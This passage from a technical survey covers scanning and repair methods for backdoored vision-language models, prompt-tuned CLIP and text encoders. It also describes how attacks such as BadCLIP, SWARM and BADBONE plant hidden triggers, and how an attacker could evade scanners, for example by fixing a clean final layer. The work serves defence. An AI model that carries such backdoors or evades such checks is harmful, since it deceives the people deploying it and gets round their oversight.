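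The cluster search is also slower and needs more data. It took about 20 minutes per encoder using 10% of ImageNet-100's training images (roughly 12,700). In one CIFAR-10 experiment, cutting the share of training images from 10% to 5% reduced accuracy from 80% to 71%. SSL-Cleanse has a false-alarm rate of about 12%, so it is better suited to choosing encoders for closer inspection than to rejecting them.

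### Scanning a complete vision-language model

Developers also connect image encoders to language models to build systems that answer questions about pictures. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scans these systems without searching for a trigger. It feeds ordinary images to the suspect model and to the official clean model with the same architecture, then compares how the first layer of the language model in each distributes attention over the parts of each image.

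The scanner converts the attention into shares pⱼ that add up to one and calculates their Tsallis entropy:

H = (1 − Σ pⱼ^q) / (q − 1)

The constant q controls how much small shares count. With q = 2 and four image parts, equal shares give an entropy of 0.75, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.48. The scanner measures how far each entropy is from the clean model's typical value. It flags the suspect model if an AUROC comparing the two models' deviations is at least 0.8.

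EntropyScan had an average F1 score of 98.5% and an AUROC of 0.966 across three attacks and two vision-language models, LLaVA and Otter. A scan took about four seconds on four graphics cards. The method doesn't depend on the size of the trigger. However, it needs a trusted original model, and harmless fine-tuning can also change a model's attention. EntropyScan examines attention inside the language model, so a positive result doesn't establish that the backdoor is in the image encoder.

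## Scanning prompt-tuned vision models

Scanning the encoders of a prompt-tuned CLIP model cannot reveal a backdoor in the trained prompt. A scanner has to test how the prompt affects the classifier's decisions, which depend on both image and text embeddings.

### How CLIP and CoCoOp classify an image

CLIP compares an image's embedding with a text embedding for each class. Write f for the image encoder, g for the text encoder, cᵢ for the name of class i, and V for the words around the name, such as "a photo of a". The probability that image x belongs to class i is

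P(i | x) = exp(sim(f(x), g(V, cᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(f(x), g(V, cⱼ))/τ)

where sim is the cosine similarity and τ is a temperature that CLIP learned during pretraining. A low temperature turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a photograph of a dog has similarities of 0.30 with "dog", 0.27 with "cat" and 0.25 with "truck". The probabilities are then 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%.

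Prompt-tuning replaces the words in V with trainable vectors v₁ to v_M. An early method, CoOp, uses the same vectors for every image. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, found that these fixed vectors worked poorly for classes that were not in the training data. They introduced CoCoOp, which adds a meta-network h that adjusts the vectors for each image:

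P(i | x) = exp(sim(f(x), g(V(x), cᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(f(x), g(V(x), cⱼ))/τ)

V(x) = (v₁ + h(f(x)), …, v_M + h(f(x)))

The meta-network takes the image embedding and produces one vector, which CoCoOp adds to each of the M prompt vectors. In a typical setup with four prompt vectors, the meta-network reduces the embedding from 512 numbers to 32 and expands it back to 512, so training adjusts only about 35,000 numbers, including the prompt vectors. Over 11 datasets, CoCoOp averaged 71.7% accuracy on new classes, compared with 63.2% for CoOp. On the classes used in training, it averaged 80.5%, slightly below CoOp's 82.7%.

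### How a backdoor can sit in the meta-network

An ordinary image classifier has no text encoder, so a trigger can only work by changing the image's representation. In CoCoOp, the image also determines the prompts, so a trigger can change the text embeddings. In the dog example, suppose a trigger makes the meta-network change the prompts so that the similarity with "cat" rises from 0.27 to 0.33. If the other two similarities stay the same, the probability of "cat" rises to 95%. The meta-network adds the same vector to the prompts for every class, but the text encoder combines it with each class name, so one class can gain more than the others.

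*BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao et al., 2023) demonstrated this kind of backdoor using 16 training images per class and a trigger too faint to see. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of triggered images from the classes used in training and 99.0% of those from new classes. Accuracy on clean images from the training classes was 79.6%, about one percentage point below normal CoCoOp.

To separate the trigger's effect on the image embedding from its effect on the text, Bai and colleagues varied independently whether the image encoder received a clean or triggered image and which version the prompts were computed from. Similarity with the attacker's target class was highest on average when both used the triggered image. They also trained a backdoor with fixed prompts, which a trigger cannot alter. It still succeeded on 95.3% of images from the training classes, but on only 2.2% from new classes. The change in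 the image embedding can therefore be enough on the training classes, while the change in the text makes the backdoor work on almost any image.

Jindal and colleagues plotted the image embeddings and meta-network outputs of a backdoored model. The embeddings of clean and triggered images largely overlapped, but the meta-network's outputs for triggered images formed a tight cluster. The meta-network's only input is the image embedding, so the trigger must change the embedding slightly, and the meta-network then amplifies that change.

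DECREE therefore has no planted response to find in the image encoder, and Bai and colleagues found that triggered images from different classes still had clearly separate embeddings. AMDET has nothing to find in the text encoder either, although *Assimilation Matters* reports an F1 score of 89.9% for it on 3,600 backdoored and harmlessly fine-tuned models. If AMDET did flag the text encoder, the cause might be a natural backdoor feature, since OpenAI's official CLIP has one.

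### How CLIP-Inspector searches for a trigger

CLIP-Inspector applies trigger inversion to the complete classifier. Jindal and colleagues took its 1,000 unlabelled images from the Open Images collection, leaving out pictures of the candidate classes. Unrelated images are suitable because this type of backdoor works on almost anything. For each class c, the scanner looks for one perturbation δ that makes the model assign all the images to that class:

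1. Start with random noise in which no value exceeds 4/255, or four steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.
2. Add the noise to a batch of 32 images and calculate the margin loss.
3. Adjust the noise to reduce the loss, and cut any value that exceeds the limit back to 4/255.
4. Repeat for one pass through the images, which takes 32 adjustments.
5. Record the average loss during the search, and measure the perturbation's ASR on images held back from it.

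Write lₖ for the similarity between an image and class k, including the effect of the meta-network. The margin loss is

L(δ) = −average of [l_c(x + δ) − max over k ≠ c of lₖ(x + δ)]

If an altered image has a similarity of 0.31 with the candidate class and 0.27 with its closest rival, it contributes −0.04 to the average margin loss. The loss uses the gap because raising the candidate's similarity doesn't change the label if a rival's rises just as much. In tests on BadCLIP models for four datasets, perturbations found with the margin loss made the models assign the backdoored class to 91.1% of images. Cross-entropy loss gave 81.5%, and maximising the candidate's similarity alone gave 77.7%.

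The published losses are sometimes below −8, although two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2. The software probably divides the similarities by τ first, as CLIP does when it computes probabilities. Anyone reimplementing the method should check this, because if τ differs between models, so does the scale of the loss, which affects its average across images and classes.

A backdoored class should have a high ASR and a low loss. CLIP-Inspector combines the two in

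S(c) = z_ASR(c) − z_loss(c)

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average for all candidate classes. A class whose ASR is four standard deviations above average and whose loss is three below it has a score of 4 − (−3) = 7. The scanner then divides each score by the standard deviation of all the scores, and flags the model if the highest result is at least 2.

A backdoor's target class can stand out clearly from the others. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, the search reached an ASR of 94.7% for the target class of a BadCLIP model and no more than about 28% for any other class. In the clean model, the same class reached only 7.5%, but another reached about 34%. Because faint noise can redirect about a third of the images even without a backdoor, the scanner compares classes.

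The search needs a reasonable number of images. With 1,000 images, the perturbations for the target classes of BadCLIP models worked on 95.3% of images on average over ten datasets. This average fell to 89.2% with 500 images and 60% with 100, when the perturbations worked on just 1% of images in the action-recognition dataset UCF101. Using images from the model's own task raised the average only to 98.6%.

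### Results on 50 models

Jindal and colleagues trained one clean and four backdoored CoCoOp models for each of ten datasets, all with the same CLIP vision transformer. The four attacks were BadCLIP and three that they adapted from attacks on ordinary image classifiers. Of those three, Blended uses visible noise, SIBA faintly changes about 3% of the pixels, and WaNet warps the picture.

CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models (94%) correctly. Since 40 of the 50 were backdoored, calling every model backdoored would have been 80% accurate. The AUROC of 0.973 is more informative, because it means the backdoored model had the higher score in about 389 of the 400 possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean model.

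| Scanner | AUROC | Target classes correctly identified (of 40) | Other classes flagged | Time for 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | 0.973 | 37 | 3 | Under 1 hour |
| Pixel Backdoor | 0.687 | 24 | 55 | 8 hours |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.495 | 4 | 140 | 6 hours |

Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor assume that the trigger changes few pixels, and they don't limit how strongly each pixel can change. In the Caltech101 models, Neural Cleanse found a patch that made the model assign more than 99% of images to the target class, whether or not the model had a backdoor. The scan then depended on the patch's size, which is little help in detecting a trigger spread over the whole picture.

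CLIP-Inspector can detect a backdoor without reproducing the real trigger. It identified the target in all ten Blended models, although that trigger changes pixels by at least ten times the scanner's limit. It also found the SIBA backdoor in the ImageNet model, where the attacker's trigger worked on only about 20% of images from the training classes. A faint change to every pixel was apparently enough to exploit the same weakness.

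The three errors were a false alarm and two missed backdoors:

- CLIP-Inspector flagged the clean model for FGVC, which distinguishes types of aircraft.
- It missed the WaNet backdoor in the model for DTD, a set of textures.
- It missed the BadCLIP backdoor in the model for EuroSAT, which classifies land use in satellite images.

The published counts also imply that it flagged the WaNet model for EuroSAT because of the wrong class. That would not affect the verdict, but it could mislead someone who used the result to repair the model.

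All three datasets have classes that are hard for CLIP to separate. On new classes, the clean models scored 32% for aircraft, 50% for textures and 48% for satellite images. Jindal and colleagues suggest that a backdoored class stands out less when the model already confuses its classes, and they argue that nobody would bother to attack such a poor model. That last argument is weak for EuroSAT, where the clean model was 91% accurate on the classes it had trained on. The EuroSAT errors may be partly due to having only ten candidate classes. With so few, an extreme score increases the standard deviation enough that the rescaled score can't be more than 3.

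The false-alarm rate is very uncertain because the test included only ten clean models. One false alarm in ten is compatible with a true rate from less than 1% to about 45%.

CLIP-Inspector can also find backdoors outside the meta-network, because it tests the classifier's decisions without assuming which component causes them. Jindal and colleagues planted backdoors in the image encoders of three CLIP models that had no meta-network, and the unchanged scanner detected all three. Later sections cover how they used recovered perturbations to repair models and tested an attacker who knew the scanner.

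### Is two standard deviations a sensible threshold?

A normally distributed score has only a 2.3% chance of being two standard deviations or more above average. But CLIP-Inspector takes the highest of up to 50 scores. If the scores of a clean model were independent and normal, the chance that at least one would reach the threshold is

1 − 0.97725⁵⁰ ≈ 68%

Even though three of the datasets had fewer than 50 candidate classes, the ten clean models should have produced about six false alarms. They produced only one, so something besides the small number of classes must have kept their scores below the threshold. The scores may not follow a normal distribution, since they combine two related measurements of the same search.

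Another possible explanation is an extra rule that Jindal and colleagues use in a supplementary experiment, where they treat a score as invalid if the recovered perturbation works on less than half of the images. The main description of the method doesn't include this rule. If they also used it in the main test, it would have cleared the Caltech101 model however unusual its highest score was, because no class got above about 34%. The low number of false alarms would then depend more on the 50% requirement than on the two standard deviations.

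It is also unclear which score the threshold applies to. With 50 classes, no score can be more than 7 standard deviations above the mean, but some published scores exceed 13. These are probably values of S(c) before the final division. A threshold of 2 would be less strict for those values.

Jindal and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on a small set of known clean and backdoored models where possible, then keeping the number of classes and images the same for later scans. A threshold that works for ten classes will raise more false alarms for 50. Their ImageNet test used 50 candidate classes, one of which was always the attacker's target. A customer with a 1,000-class model wouldn't know which 50 to choose. Scanning all 1,000 would take up to 20 hours at the published speed and give a clean model far more chances to produce an unusual score.

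### Inspecting a visual prompt on its own

Some prompts are images, such as visual prompts that form a border of pixels around each picture. A border 30 pixels wide on a 224-by-224 image has 23,280 pixels. A contractor can plant a backdoor in this border while the model stays clean.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, tested whether a detector could recognise such a border without running the model. They made 340 clean and 340 backdoored prompts for CLIP on CIFAR-10, varying the size and position of the trigger and the share of poisoned training data. They placed each prompt on a black image and trained a small convolutional network to tell the two kinds apart. The detector classified every test prompt correctly, and did so again when all the backdoored training prompts used triggers in the bottom right corner and the backdoored test prompts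 used triggers elsewhere.

The pixels that influenced the detector were spread around the whole border in clean prompts but concentrated in a few places in backdoored ones. Those places were not where the trigger was, so a person looking for a suspicious mark near the trigger's expected position could easily miss them.

The drawback is that the detector needed about 60 prompts as training data to work reliably, and Huang and colleagues point out that a customer who could train so many would have no reason to hire a contractor. Training them would be more reasonable for an independent auditor, who could use the detector for many customers. However, an auditor might need a new collection of prompts for each model and task. All 680 prompts in the experiment came from one model, one dataset and one attack method, so the perfect score doesn't show how the detector would perform on a prompt for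 medical images.

Huang and colleagues also tried MNTD, which trains a classifier on a model's responses to a set of chosen inputs. It had an AUROC of 1.0 with familiar trigger positions and 0.995 with new ones, but it needs a collection of example prompts. Neural Cleanse doesn't need examples, but it was unreliable. At its usual anomaly index threshold of 2, it missed many backdoored prompts on three vision models and raised many false alarms on CLIP. The index often didn't reflect whether the search had found the trigger. It was only 1.82 in one case where the search located the trigger correctly, and 3.73 in another where the search found the wrong place.

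Checking a prompt before deployment is useful only if the same prompt stays in use. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes SWARM, an attack by a cloud provider that hosts a prompt-tuned vision transformer. The provider can attach one extra prompt vector that switches the backdoor on. Across 17 datasets, the model without this vector correctly classified 60.8% of triggered images and 61.5% of clean images. With the vector attached, the trigger succeeded 97.9% of the time. If a customer tests the service while the vector is absent, the model won't respond to the trigger. Someone who holds the model and prompt files can check that they haven't changed since the scan, but a customer with only online access cannot.

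### When the prompt is clean but the backbone is not

Users who train their own visual prompt still depend on the frozen model beneath it, often called the backbone. BADBONE, an attack by Yang and colleagues (a different Yang from SWARM's first author), plants a dormant backdoor in the backbone that activates only when a learned prompt and the trigger are both present.

Scanning the backbone and prompt separately can therefore miss the backdoor. When Yang and colleagues gave the backbone triggered images without a prompt, it assigned 0.10% of them to the target class, which matches both a clean backbone and the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes. The user's prompt is benign, so a detector that examines only prompts has nothing to find. A scan has to cover the backbone and prompt together, on a task similar to the one the attacker intended.

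A defender can prepare for such a scan by training a prompt on the suspect backbone. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 100 passes through the data took about 50 minutes on an A100 graphics card. The prompt may not have to match the one the user deploys, since the backdoor still succeeded on 97.3% of triggered images when Yang and colleagues replaced the border prompt with a fixed patch.

An unsuitable scanner can miss a backdoor even when it scans the model and prompt together. Yang and colleagues tested six backdoored models with their prompts attached. Neural Cleanse gave them anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.45, all below its detection threshold of 2. ABS, which stimulates individual neurons and tries to reconstruct a trigger, also classified all six as clean. Yang and colleagues then trained 50 MNTD classifiers and counted how many identified each model as backdoored. The results depended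 heavily on the model's architecture.

| Attacker's aim | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | BiT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen class | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| Any wrong class | 6% | 40% | 100% |

Yang and colleagues suggest comparing a backbone's behaviour across prompts and tasks, and testing the effects of the prompt and trigger separately, but they have not tried either idea.

If the user has a trusted copy of the backbone, comparing its accuracy with the suspect model's may help reveal a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a prompt gave the clean ResNet50 an accuracy of 51.6% and the backdoored one 91.0%, because the attacker had also trained the backbone on similar images. A user might mistake the higher accuracy for a sign of quality. The difference nearly disappeared when the attacker used a different set of everyday photographs to attack a ResNet18. The backdoored model's accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 54.1%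 for the clean model, and the trigger still worked on 97.6% of images.

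## Reading the weights without searching for a trigger

Trigger inversion, LMSanitator and DECREE all run the suspect model many times to search for an input that changes its behaviour. An attacker plants a backdoor by changing a model's weights, so weight analysis can skip this search and look for traces of the change in the weights. It needs no test inputs, and some scans take only milliseconds.

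Backdoors leave traces in the weights that are hard to spot. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin et al., 2024) tested whether backdoored models have larger weights, as they might because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. On ResNet image classifiers from the TrojAI programme, the average size of the weights predicted backdoors no better than guessing. But a machine learning classifier given the size of each weight matrix separately judged 64% of unfamiliar models correctly. The weights therefore contain some information about the backdoor, but no simple rule extracts it, and most methods learn from examples instead.

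### Training a classifier on other models

A meta-classifier is a classifier that takes a model as its input and labels it clean or backdoored. Yan and colleagues built one for RoBERTa-base, using the winning method from a 2022 competition:

1. Train 100 RoBERTa-base classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and vary the training settings within the ranges that TrojAI used.
2. For each layer of each model, calculate the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of the weights.
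3. Fit a random forest to these statistics for 80 of the models, and use the other 20 to choose its settings.
4. Calculate the same statistics for the suspect model and apply the forest.

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the largest weight in layer 7 exceeds a certain value. The best forest for film reviews had 50 trees that applied one test each, and the best for hate speech had 200 trees that applied up to three.

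Summarizing each layer with five statistics discards almost everything about a model with over 100 million weights, but the statistics don't depend on the order of the neurons in a hidden layer, which is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the weight matrices but not the model's behavior. The swap also leaves statistics such as the minimum and the mean unchanged, so the meta-classifier gives the same answer.

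Most of the computing time goes into training models before the first scan. At up to 25 minutes each, as in Wei and colleagues' experiments, 100 models could take 42 hours. DBS scans a model in three to ten minutes, so the meta-classifier would save time only after several hundred scans of models with the same architecture and task.

The models used to train the forest also have to resemble the suspect model. The forest learns the usual statistics of clean and backdoored models, but those statistics depend on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on the backdoor. Yan and colleagues found that training a backdoored model much more intensively moved its statistics well away from those of the backdoored examples the forest had learned from. This may help explain why their meta-classifier missed some backdoors in TrojAI's round 9.

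### Using individual weights

Huster and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, could separate clean from backdoored models using individual weights. Their standard method subtracts the original pretrained model's weights from those of each model being classified and divides each matrix by its standard deviation. It then picks the 25 most informative matrices and, within them, the 1,000 weights that individually best separate the two groups. A logistic regression on these 1,000 values gives the probability of a backdoor.

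Subtracting the original leaves only what fine-tuning changed. In a TrojAI round on question answering, this raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97.

Picking 1,000 weights from millions risks finding patterns that are due to chance. If a defender had 72 models, half of them backdoored, and ten million independent weights that contained no information about the backdoor, the best-scoring weight would still have an AUROC of about 0.85 on those models. Only results on models that weren't used to select the weights are evidence that the method works, and TrojAI tested it on such models.

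Individual weights can be compared across models only if the neurons are in the same order. This is usually true of models fine-tuned from the same original, but not of models trained from scratch. For models trained from scratch, Huster and colleagues sort the values in each matrix. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers trained from scratch on traffic signs. For fine-tuned vision transformers, it lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.81 because it discarded useful information about position.

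### TrojAI's results

Reese and colleagues report results for this linear classifier and for a second method, which calculates more statistics for each layer, including some based on singular values. Both methods were tested in four rounds.

| Task | AUROC, layer statistics | AUROC, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
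| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The question-answering result is the most relevant to text encoders, and it nearly matches the best other entry in that round, which reached 0.99. Weight analysis did worse in round 9, which covered three text tasks. A classifier using histograms of weights and eigenvalues reached only 0.77, well below the Purdue team's inversion scanner.

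The linear classifier did worst on object detection, where it performed close to chance, though another team's entry reached 0.93. The layer-statistics method also took much longer on object detectors, 34 hours compared with about 50 minutes for all the question-answering models, because it extracted far more features from the detectors.

Reese and colleagues also found that detection became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. They suggest that a large network has spare capacity, so an attacker can spread a backdoor over many small changes. A simple task makes detection harder still because it leaves more of the network unused. By this argument, a two-label spam filter built on RoBERTa-large would be hard to scan. But larger models also produce more features, which require more training examples, so the detector's small training set may explain part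 of the decline.

### DFBScanner and the final layer

The final layer of a classifier is a natural place to look, because every backdoor that forces a label has to act through it. For an image with feature vector f, the score for class i is wᵢ · f + bᵢ, where wᵢ is that class's row of weights and bᵢ is its bias. When an attacker trains on a triggered image labelled as the target class t, each step changes the target's row by

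learning rate × (1 − p) × f

where p is the probability that the model currently gives to t. At first p is small, so the steps are large. In many networks the features cannot be negative, so these steps add positive weight to the row. Triggered images of every class push the same row upwards, whereas a normal class receives such pushes only from its own images.

One TrojAI team added up the weights in each row of the final layer and tested whether the largest total was an outlier. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* that this test caught only 64% of backdoored models in a more varied collection. In one ResNet18, for example, the target class had an ordinary average weight but the largest bias. How training changes the final layer depends on how far the trigger moves the features. If the shift is large, training tends to make the target class's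 row larger, while if it is small, training tends to adjust particular weights or raise the bias.

Their scanner, DFBScanner, combines many measurements. Twelve basic indicators describe each class:

- the mean, absolute mean, variance and standard deviation of its weights
- three measures of the overall size of its row
- its bias, and two combinations of bias and weights
- how far its row points away from the other rows, and a measure of how certain the model is about the class

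DFBScanner also compares each indicator across classes in four ways, such as how many standard deviations it is from the average. These comparisons bring the total to 60 indicators. A thirteenth basic indicator, which combines weights and bias, adds two more.

Not all 62 indicators are useful for every architecture, so Yu and colleagues select a subset for each combination of architecture and dataset. The scanner averages the selected indicators to give each class a score. It then flags the suspect model if the cosine similarity between its scores and the average scores of clean models is below a threshold. The class with the highest score is the likely target. For example, with four classes, the clean average might be (0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6) and the suspect's scores (0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2). The similarity is about 0.77, and the third class is the suspected target.

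DFBScanner detected 97.17% of 1,200 backdoored image classifiers and wrongly flagged 0.95% of 210 clean ones. These headline figures come from the smaller of two tests. In the larger test, it detected 97.22% of 4,320 backdoored models but wrongly flagged 4.19% of 382 clean ones, or 16 models, where the headline rate would give three or four.

A scan took about one millisecond on an ordinary processor. Neural Cleanse took more than six minutes on a graphics card for a model with ten classes and over 24 hours for one with 200.

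Yu and colleagues call the method data-free because the user needs no images, but they trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the indicators and thresholds for 18 combinations of architecture and dataset. The clean average also has one entry per class, so a user with a new set of classes would need new clean models. A user with many models for the same task could instead look for those whose scores differ from the rest. In the largest such test, this found 51 of 54 backdoored models and flagged no clean ones, but it relies on most of the models being clean.

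### Why DFBScanner cannot judge a bare encoder

DFBScanner reads one row of weights per class, and an encoder without a classification head has no such rows. Training a head on the suspect encoder would not solve the problem. A backdoored classifier's final layer shows traces of the backdoor because the attacker trained it on triggered images. A defender would train the new head on clean images, so its weights could look normal even if the classifier assigned every triggered image to the attacker's target class.

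The same limitation applies to most systems that LMSanitator was designed for, in which the victim trains the head. DFBScanner is better suited to a complete image classifier from a contractor. Even then, a contractor who knows the scanner could evade it by taking the final layer from a clean model and keeping it fixed.

### Finding a trigger token in the weights

The methods so far detect whether a model has a backdoor and, at most, identify its target class. Khilar (2026) recovers part of the trigger without running the suspect model, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The experiments used small text-generating models that answered questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored model agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested.

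If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a certain token, the matrices that process that token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Let ΔW be the difference between a matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned model. Let x(k) be the vector that this matrix normally receives for token k. The salience of the token is

σ(k) = average length of ΔW x(k)

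over the related matrices in one part of a layer. The vectors x(k) come from the original base model. Khilar runs it on every token in the vocabulary after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the results. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics card for 50,000 tokens, and the results can serve for every later scan of models with the same base.

Salience alone is a poor guide, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models had saliences with a correlation of 0.78. The scanner therefore calculates the salience for every pair of clean fine-tuned models and uses the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) to compute

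z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose "capital" has a salience of 0.30 and "ledger" has 0.12. If clean pairs average 0.28 for "capital" with a standard deviation of 0.04, and 0.04 for "ledger" with a standard deviation of 0.01, then z is 0.5 for "capital" and 8 for "ledger", so "ledger" is far more suspicious. In three models that Khilar scanned both ways, the method found a trigger token in all three with this step and in none without it.

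The scanner repeats the calculation for the attention and feed-forward parts of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, skipping any part whose weights are identical to the base model's. It takes each token's highest z and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters.

Khilar fixed these rules before testing them on new triggers. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The training data also contained harmless phrases that shared a word with the trigger, such as "Safety ledger:", which made the test strict. But the 14 models had only six different triggers, all two-word phrases followed by a colon, and the attacker had put the trigger in 12.5% of the training prompts.

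The method needs the original base model, at least five clean models fine-tuned from it, and one more clean model for comparison. The clean models can come from an unrelated task, but their training settings matter when the method is used for detection. Two of six clean models raised false alarms after training at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

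A high-ranking token shows where fine-tuning changed the weights, but those changes may not be what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working but its trigger still ranked first.

### What would have to hold for BERT

Khilar tested the method on SmolLM2 and GPT-2, which are decoders, but not on any encoders. To use it on a BERT-type encoder, a defender would need the exact checkpoint from which the attacker started. A defender could realistically get this for a modified copy of BERT-base or RoBERTa-base, but not for an encoder that its publisher trained from scratch. Prompt-tuning would help, because the user's own training wouldn't obscure the attacker's changes.

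The clean models would be harder to obtain. POR and NeuBA train an encoder to produce fixed outputs, which may change its weights quite differently from fine-tuning on a labelled task. The clean examples might therefore have to include encoders with further word-prediction training. The vectors x(k) would also need a new definition, because a decoder uses only the preceding words, whereas BERT uses the words on both sides. A defender would have to place each token inside complete sentences. Finally, the trigger would have to leave a detectable trace in the matrices that process its token. This is plausible, since the CLS vector can respond to the trigger only by using information from the trigger's position, but nobody has shown it for a planted vector.

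BERT offers a simpler clue if the attacker also changed the embedding table, which Khilar kept frozen. *Fine-mixing* (2022) ranks words by

‖δᵢ‖ / log(max(fᵢ, 20))

where δᵢ is the change in word i's embedding from the original BERT and fᵢ is the word's frequency. Common words get more updates during ordinary training, so a large change in a rare word is more suspicious. According to Khilar's summary of that work, a trigger word scored 0.4353 while ordinary words scored below 0.1. This ranking needs the original BERT and word counts, but no collection of clean models. It cannot find anything if the attacker leaves the embeddings alone.

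### Weight analysis and inversion compared

| Method | Inputs to run through the suspect | Other models needed | Time per scan | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion for text | Usually a few clean texts | Some known models to set a threshold | Minutes to hours | A candidate trigger and target label |
| Meta-classifier | None | About 100 clean and backdoored models | Very short | Neither |
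| DFBScanner | None | Clean and backdoored models for each architecture and task | About 1 millisecond | The target class |
| Token ranking | None | The base model and at least six clean fine-tuned models | Not reported; under 15 minutes of setup per base model | One trigger token |

Weight analysis is most efficient for someone who scans many similar models, such as a model hub. A company with one unusual encoder would have to build the reference collection for a single scan, so inversion would probably take less work. Inversion also produces evidence that a user can check by inserting the candidate trigger and seeing whether the label changes, while a meta-classifier gives only a probability. Reese and colleagues therefore suggest using weight analysis to screen models quickly and inversion to verify the ones it flags.

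## Removing or containing a backdoor once it is suspected

When a scan flags an encoder, the user can discard it, keep it but filter what goes through it, or try to repair it. Discarding it is usually best if a trusted replacement exists. For example, someone who downloaded a modified RoBERTa-base from a stranger can get the original for free. Replacing an encoder is harder if it had specialised training. It is also harder if a company runs many tasks on it, because prompts trained for one encoder don't work with another.

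Prompt-tuning lets a single frozen encoder serve spam detection, topic classification and other tasks at once. Only some backdoor remedies preserve this advantage.

| Remedy | Encoder's weights | Can several tasks still share one encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Discard and replace the encoder | New | Yes, after training new prompts and heads |
| Filter inputs or monitor outputs | Unchanged | Yes |
| Train the added layers to resist the backdoor | Unchanged | Yes, but each task needs its own training |
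| Repair the encoder for one task | Changed | No, each task needs its own copy |
| Repair the encoder for general use | Changed | Yes, but prompts and heads may need retraining |

### Monitoring the output of a frozen encoder

LMSanitator's monitor compares each new output with the list of vectors from a long search. Wei and colleagues check the output that the classifier already uses, because a triggered text still gives nearly the planted vector when a prompt is attached. This avoids a separate pass through the bare encoder, which would double the work. On RoBERTa-base, processing 1,000 texts took 12.1 seconds without a monitor, 13.3 seconds with this check and 23.4 seconds with a separate pass.

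The monitor checks only whether each number in the encoder's output is positive or negative. If the planted vector is (1, 1, −1, −1) and the output is (0.7, 1.2, −0.4, −0.9), all four signs match, although the sizes differ. The monitor flags a text if more than 80% of the signs match any vector on the list. This requires at least 615 matching signs for an encoder with 768 outputs and at least 820 for one with 1,024.

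The output signs for clean texts are less random than coin flips. Coin flips would produce an average of 384 matches out of 768, with a standard deviation of about 14, and the chance of reaching 615 would be around 10⁻⁶⁶. Wei and colleagues found that the match rate for clean texts was typically below 70%, or at most 537 signs. That limit is 11 standard deviations above the coin-flip average, so if clean texts come anywhere near it, the coin-flip model is wrong. An encoder probably gives many of its outputs the same sign for most texts, which would make some vectors match far more than half the time.

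The tiny probability is therefore not a realistic false-alarm rate. The measured gap is better evidence, because triggered texts usually matched more than 90% of the signs. A user can also run a few thousand clean texts through the monitor and check that none comes close to matching 80% of the signs.

### Deleting the trigger

After flagging a text, LMSanitator tries to remove the trigger so that the classifier can label the rest:

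1. Delete the first word and run the shortened text through the encoder.
2. If the output no longer matches, classify the shortened text. Otherwise, put the word back and delete the next one.
3. If no single deletion works, try every pair of neighbouring words, then every group of three, up to a set maximum.

Suppose a 100-word email has a two-word trigger at words 60 and 61, and both words must be removed to disable it. The search tries removing each of the 100 single words and then 60 adjacent pairs, so it runs the encoder 160 times. A clean email needs no extra runs. If the search reaches the maximum without success, the safe choice is to reject the text.

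Wei and colleagues tested this defence on the 72 combinations of encoder, attack and task described earlier. The ASR fell below 5% in 50 of them and below 1% in 40, but stayed above 15% in five.

| Attack | Combinations | ASR below 1% | ASR below 5% | ASR above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToP | 24 | 22 | 23 | 1 |
| POR | 24 | 15 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuBA | 24 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 72 | 40 | 50 | 5 |

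The worst result was for NeuBA on BERT-base, where the attack success rate for star ratings fell only from 81% to 37%. Wei and colleagues suspect that some clean sentences also set off NeuBA's backdoor. If so, inserting a trigger may produce an output that isn't on the list.

The defence was also less consistent for name recognition. With the monitor in place, triggers lowered the F1 score by at most about two points on one dataset, but they still lowered BERT-large's score by 62 points on the other.

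All these results assume a nearly perfect search, because Wei and colleagues added to the monitor's list any planted vectors that the search had missed. They argue that this is reasonable because an attacker doesn't know which vectors the defender has found. However, the attacker in their scenario can probe the service and would soon notice if one trigger still worked. The search found 94.8% of planted vectors. If the misses were independent, about 27% of encoders with six planted vectors would have at least one missing from the list (1 − 0.948⁶). The published success rates are therefore too optimistic for some encoders.

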